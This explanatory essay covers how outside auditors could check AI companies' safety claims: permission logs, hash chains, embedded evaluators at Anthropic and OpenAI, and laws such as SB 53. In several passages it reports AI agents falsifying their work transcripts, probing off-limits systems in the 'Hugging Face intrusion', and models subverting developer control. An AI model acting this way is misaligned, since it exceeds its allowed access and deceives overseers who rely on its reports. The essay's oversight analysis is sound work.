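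Next, the auditor needs the complete permission log, which in this example lists 5,000 credentials with the time each began and stopped working. To check that nothing is missing, the auditor has to compare the log with other records. The company's bills for computing time might show 1,000 agent runs when the log lists only 990. The auditor can also pick successful logins at random from the systems' own logs and look for their credentials in the permission log. For the same reason, accountants checking a warehouse pick items from the shelf and look for them on the inventory list, as well as checking that listed items are there.

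The auditor then compares the times in the permission log with what the systems themselves recorded, ideally on machines that an outside supplier runs. Checking a random 300 of the 5,000 by hand would be a poor way to test a claim about "every" credential. If *k* credentials still worked after the deadline, then:

P(the sample includes at least one of them) ≈ 1 − 0.94^*k*

| Credentials that still worked | Chance that the sample includes one |
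|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 10 | 46% |
| 50 | 95% |

A program should therefore compare all 5,000, and the auditor can use the hand-checked sample to make sure the program reads the logs correctly. If nobody tried a key after the deadline, the login records don't show whether it would have worked, so the auditor also needs the system's record of when somebody disabled it.

Interviews can reveal things that no log contains. The auditor might separately ask the engineers who did the work whether they left any emergency account open, or whether several agents shared a login. The answers will be less useful if staff are afraid to give them, which is one reason OpenAI's October firings matter to auditors.

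A repeat test shows whether the company could do it again. The auditor declares a mock incident without warning, gives test agents a variety of credentials, has one agent create its own account, and tries all the credentials and the account 24 hours later. This can't prove what happened on 4 March, but a company that fails the drill probably also failed under the pressure of a real incident.

Finally, the auditor publishes the result and describes what the company removed:

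> Of 5,000 credentials, 4,988 stopped working by the deadline. Nine worked for up to seven hours longer, and we could not establish when the other three stopped. The company removed the names of 14 systems from this report, but nothing that affects these figures.

The original claim was false because it said "every". But readers also learn that the lapse was small, which they could not have learned from a verdict of "not verified" alone.

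All this would be roughly a level 2 audit. If somebody had erased an agent from the bills, the permission log and the system logs, the auditor would probably never have known about it.

### How a hash chain exposes changes to a log

A tamper-evident log makes such erasures harder to hide. The simplest kind uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, changing one character gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

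In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it. For three entries, with "+" meaning that one text follows the other:

F1 = hash(entry 1)

F2 = hash(F1 + entry 2)

F3 = hash(F2 + entry 3)

Suppose staff revoked a key seven hours late, and someone later changed the time in entry 2 from 19:00 to 11:00 to hide it. The fingerprints here are invented, and real ones are much longer.

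| Entry | Original text | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March, 09:00: agent 12 receives key K | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 4 March, 19:00: staff revoke key K | a940 | 03bd |
| 3 | 4 March, 20:00: staff close the incident | 52f8 | e617 |

Changing entry 2 alters its fingerprint and the one after it. If the company sent the auditor "52f8" on the evening of 4 March, the auditor can recalculate the chain, get "e617" and know that somebody has altered the log. Without that outside copy, whoever changed the entry could recalculate every later fingerprint, and the log would look unaltered. A fingerprint reveals nothing about the entries, so a company could send one every hour.

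The chain shows only that nobody has changed the log since the fingerprint left the company. If an engineer originally entered a false time of "11:00", the chain preserves it. The chain doesn't reveal a key that nobody logged. It also wouldn't have helped much with the transcripts that OpenAI's agents falsified as they worked, because it would have preserved the false entries too. The auditor in the example therefore still needs the systems' own records and the drill.

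Brundage and colleagues list tamper-evident logging only at level 4, where it has to cover a company's entire infrastructure. Making a single permission log tamper-evident would be far easier, and there seems to be no good reason to wait for level 4 before asking for that.

### Cotra's objection that there is little to verify yet

Most real safety claims would fail at the first step of that example. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

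Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, such as whether to pause development, and it was unclear who would make the final decision. Immature science explains some of this, but a company that copied the best practice already in use on each criterion would have scored 51%. The scores describe what the policies promised in 2025, not how the companies behaved, so a careful company with a badly written policy would have scored poorly.

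Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to seize control, and no company makes public claims that cover all the important questions about that risk. She wants outside investigators to work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the danger and finding inventive ways to test them.

She also wants them to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, for three reasons. Companies mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, because it is hard for competitors to share details privately. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from going fast, could help set safety standards. And readers could tell which investigators were good. She admits that the account of the Hugging Face intrusion she co-wrote after six days at OpenAI fell short of full openness, since it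 left out the team's code and the team's instructions to its AI tools.

Brundage and colleagues would probably reply that their proposal already allows for much of this. Their auditors would choose their own measurements and could widen an inquiry if they found something unexpected. They ask companies to publish "verifiable, scoped claims", and a company that expects an audit has a reason to write claims an auditor can test. They also argue that some evidence will always be too sensitive to publish, so someone independent must examine it. The two sides overlap, since three of the paper's many contributors work at METR, as Cotra does.

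Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) goes further in the direction Cotra warns about, proposing assessments designed to prove or disprove a company's safety claims. Apollo is now testing four such claims at OpenAI. One is that models have not attempted subversion (secretly undermining their developer's control) during internal use, which a single clear transcript could refute. Another is that people could detect the reasoning behind subversion, which is closer to a prediction.

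Cotra is right about loss of control, where a precise claim would often be about the wrong thing. Her objection is much weaker for passwords, staffing and computing power. OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its computing power was specific enough to check, but outsiders lacked the records to do so.

### What the assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI may see and publish

Sam Altman matched Amodei's September promise to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes how METR's team works in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

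| Assessor | Scope | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, with access like an employee's | Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions but can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
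| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internals, to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and will publish some of what it learns |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards success at tasks) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

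Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic has no veto. This is a real protection, because a veto would let the company suppress a conclusion. Redactions remove only the facts behind a conclusion, but enough of them can leave it impossible for anyone outside to check, as happened with much of what METR found at Anthropic in the autumn.

The terms have still improved since the start of the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies had to approve any non-public information before METR could disclose it. Under a redaction rule, such information comes out unless the company objects.

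Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce will study at least one internal-only model, but OpenAI won't let it publish those results. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was internal-only, so Transluce could find a similar problem and be unable to tell the public. Its complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them.

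The other restriction is that Apollo can't publish what employees say in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's explanation quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This guards against gossip, but it also means that if an engineer mentions that somebody switched off a monitor, Apollo has to find the record or ask OpenAI to confirm an embarrassing fact. Apollo is at least allowed to announce that OpenAI declined, which would be a bad sign.

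*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible when a finding would help an intruder, but for other findings, a long delay could mean that the public reads about a model the company has already replaced. METR published the results of its work at Anthropic a week after its staff finished.

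Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR has a similar arrangement with Anthropic. Goodfire's position is more complicated because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, an idea Goodfire turned down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work. The assessment may still be useful to OpenAI, but outsiders shouldn't count it as an audit.

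NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees, though he is glad it exists and thinks OpenAI chose good assessors. This dispute is unusually easy to settle, because Transluce itself states that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Transluce also has to ask for anything beyond the agreed material, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can judge how much the limits mattered.

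Narrow access can still produce useful criticism. In October, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, and OpenAI responded by extending the monitoring.

### What the law requires

All these arrangements are voluntary. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI set some minimum duties, but none requires an audit of a whole company. The table gives the main terms of each as adopted.

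| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Open for signature since mid-2025; the EU's power to fine starts in August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Companies publish it | Companies publish it | Signatories send it to the EU's AI Office |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
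| Whistleblowers | Bars retaliation against staff who work on severe risks | Adds no protection of its own | Signatories promise not to retaliate |
| Outside checks | No audit required | No audit required | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |

The code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

Stelling and colleagues note that a framework under SB 53 has to cover models that a company uses only internally. But the law defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls also counts, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

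The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, and it began in a test of hacking, not of deception. OpenAI's lawyers could probably argue either way on whether California's law would require a report. The EU code is broader because it covers serious cyberattacks, but it is less clear whether it applies to a research model that a company never put on the European market.

The penalties are small. Stelling and colleagues report that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which is about the price of one level 2 audit, and that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a perverse incentive to keep their frameworks vague, since a promise to revoke every credential within 24 hours could lead to a fine, while a framework full of "as appropriate" is very hard to violate.

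A duty to report an incident is also of limited use if nobody kept the records that explain it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want companies to retain agents' activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools the agents used, and to show them to investigators on request. They divide the causes of an incident into three kinds, and the Hugging Face intrusion had all of them:

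- System factors come from how developers built and trained the agent. One of OpenAI's training runs had rewarded probing of off-limits systems.
- Contextual factors come from the task and its surroundings, such as impossible exercises and a package server with a route to the internet.
- Cognitive errors are mistakes in the agent's own reasoning, such as the belief that the scoring program would check how it had obtained an answer.

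Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that the EU had asked for root-cause analysis in a draft of its code but had not said how to do it or what information to use.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments start by refusing to buy AI for use in areas such as health and defence unless its developer has passed an audit. This would not affect companies that sell nothing to governments, so they also discuss adding an audit requirement to the existing transparency laws.

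### Whether there are enough auditors

METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to answer one question about one company. Suppose a full audit had ten questions of that size, and each of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues rated needed one every year:

2.5 × 11 × 10 × 12 = 3,300 weeks of work

At 46 working weeks a year, that would take about 72 people, the size of a small department at an accounting firm. They would be hard to hire because they would need to understand how the best models work, and AI companies can pay people with that knowledge far more than a nonprofit can. Many such people also own shares in the companies they would be auditing.

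Brundage and colleagues propose training academics to do some of the work and letting specialists join teams under a lead auditor, who is responsible for the whole audit. They would allow recent employees of AI companies to help with narrow technical tasks but not to lead. AI tools will presumably do much of the reading, as they did in the Hugging Face investigation, and someone will have to check their work.

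Auditors also need some legal protection. A small nonprofit that publishes an honest but damaging report could face a lawsuit from a company thousands of times its size. The paper recommends a legal "safe harbour" for auditors who follow good practice, carefully designed so that the auditor and the company don't both escape blame when something goes wrong.

### Trade secrets and security

Companies have good reasons to worry about what auditors see. An evaluator who works at both Anthropic and OpenAI could unintentionally carry ideas from one to the other, and the evaluator's laptop might be easier to steal information from than either company's network.

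Other industries have ways to limit these dangers. When one company considers buying another, a small team often examines the target's secrets in an isolated "clean room" and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would give an unfair advantage. AI auditors could similarly work on an AI company's premises and machines, with different auditors seeing different information. Software might eventually let an auditor test a model without the auditor seeing the model or the company seeing the test. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in real use.

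Keeping the test questions secret from the company is as important as keeping the model secret from the auditor, because a company that has seen the questions can train its next model to answer them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep evaluators' test material or train on it without permission.

They recommend giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a shorter version that the auditor confirms is fair. Today, METR can complain publicly about a redaction at Anthropic, but under this proposal an arbitrator would settle disputes about redactions and could overrule the company. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst about what it withheld, as financial auditors sometimes do.

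### Who checks the checkers

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take away. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

Gyges also objects to METR's social ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre it shares with some of those employees. He thinks that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw. He has a point, but METR still provides some check, since it told the public that Anthropic might already have crossed its own warning threshold. The better objection is that no rule guarantees METR's independence, so outsiders have to infer it from METR's behaviour.

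Financial auditors work under rules, yet they missed or tolerated enormous frauds at Enron and Wirecard. Such failures happen partly because an auditor earns too much of its income from a few large clients. METR avoids that problem by taking no payment, but it still depends on AI companies for access. Brundage and colleagues proposed that someone other than the audited company pay for audits at levels 3 and 4, and they wanted progress on new ways of funding auditors by the end of 2026.

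After Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and can punish them. The paper proposes a similar body for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Most AI companies and audit firms would want sympathetic members on its board, so many members would have to come from outside both industries. Several governments could share the power to appoint them, making it harder for any one government to control the results.

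Such a body would take years to set up. A quicker check is to have a second team repeat an audit with the same access and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. Anthropic could do this now with the evidence it removed from METR's November report, by showing it to a team with no ties to METR.
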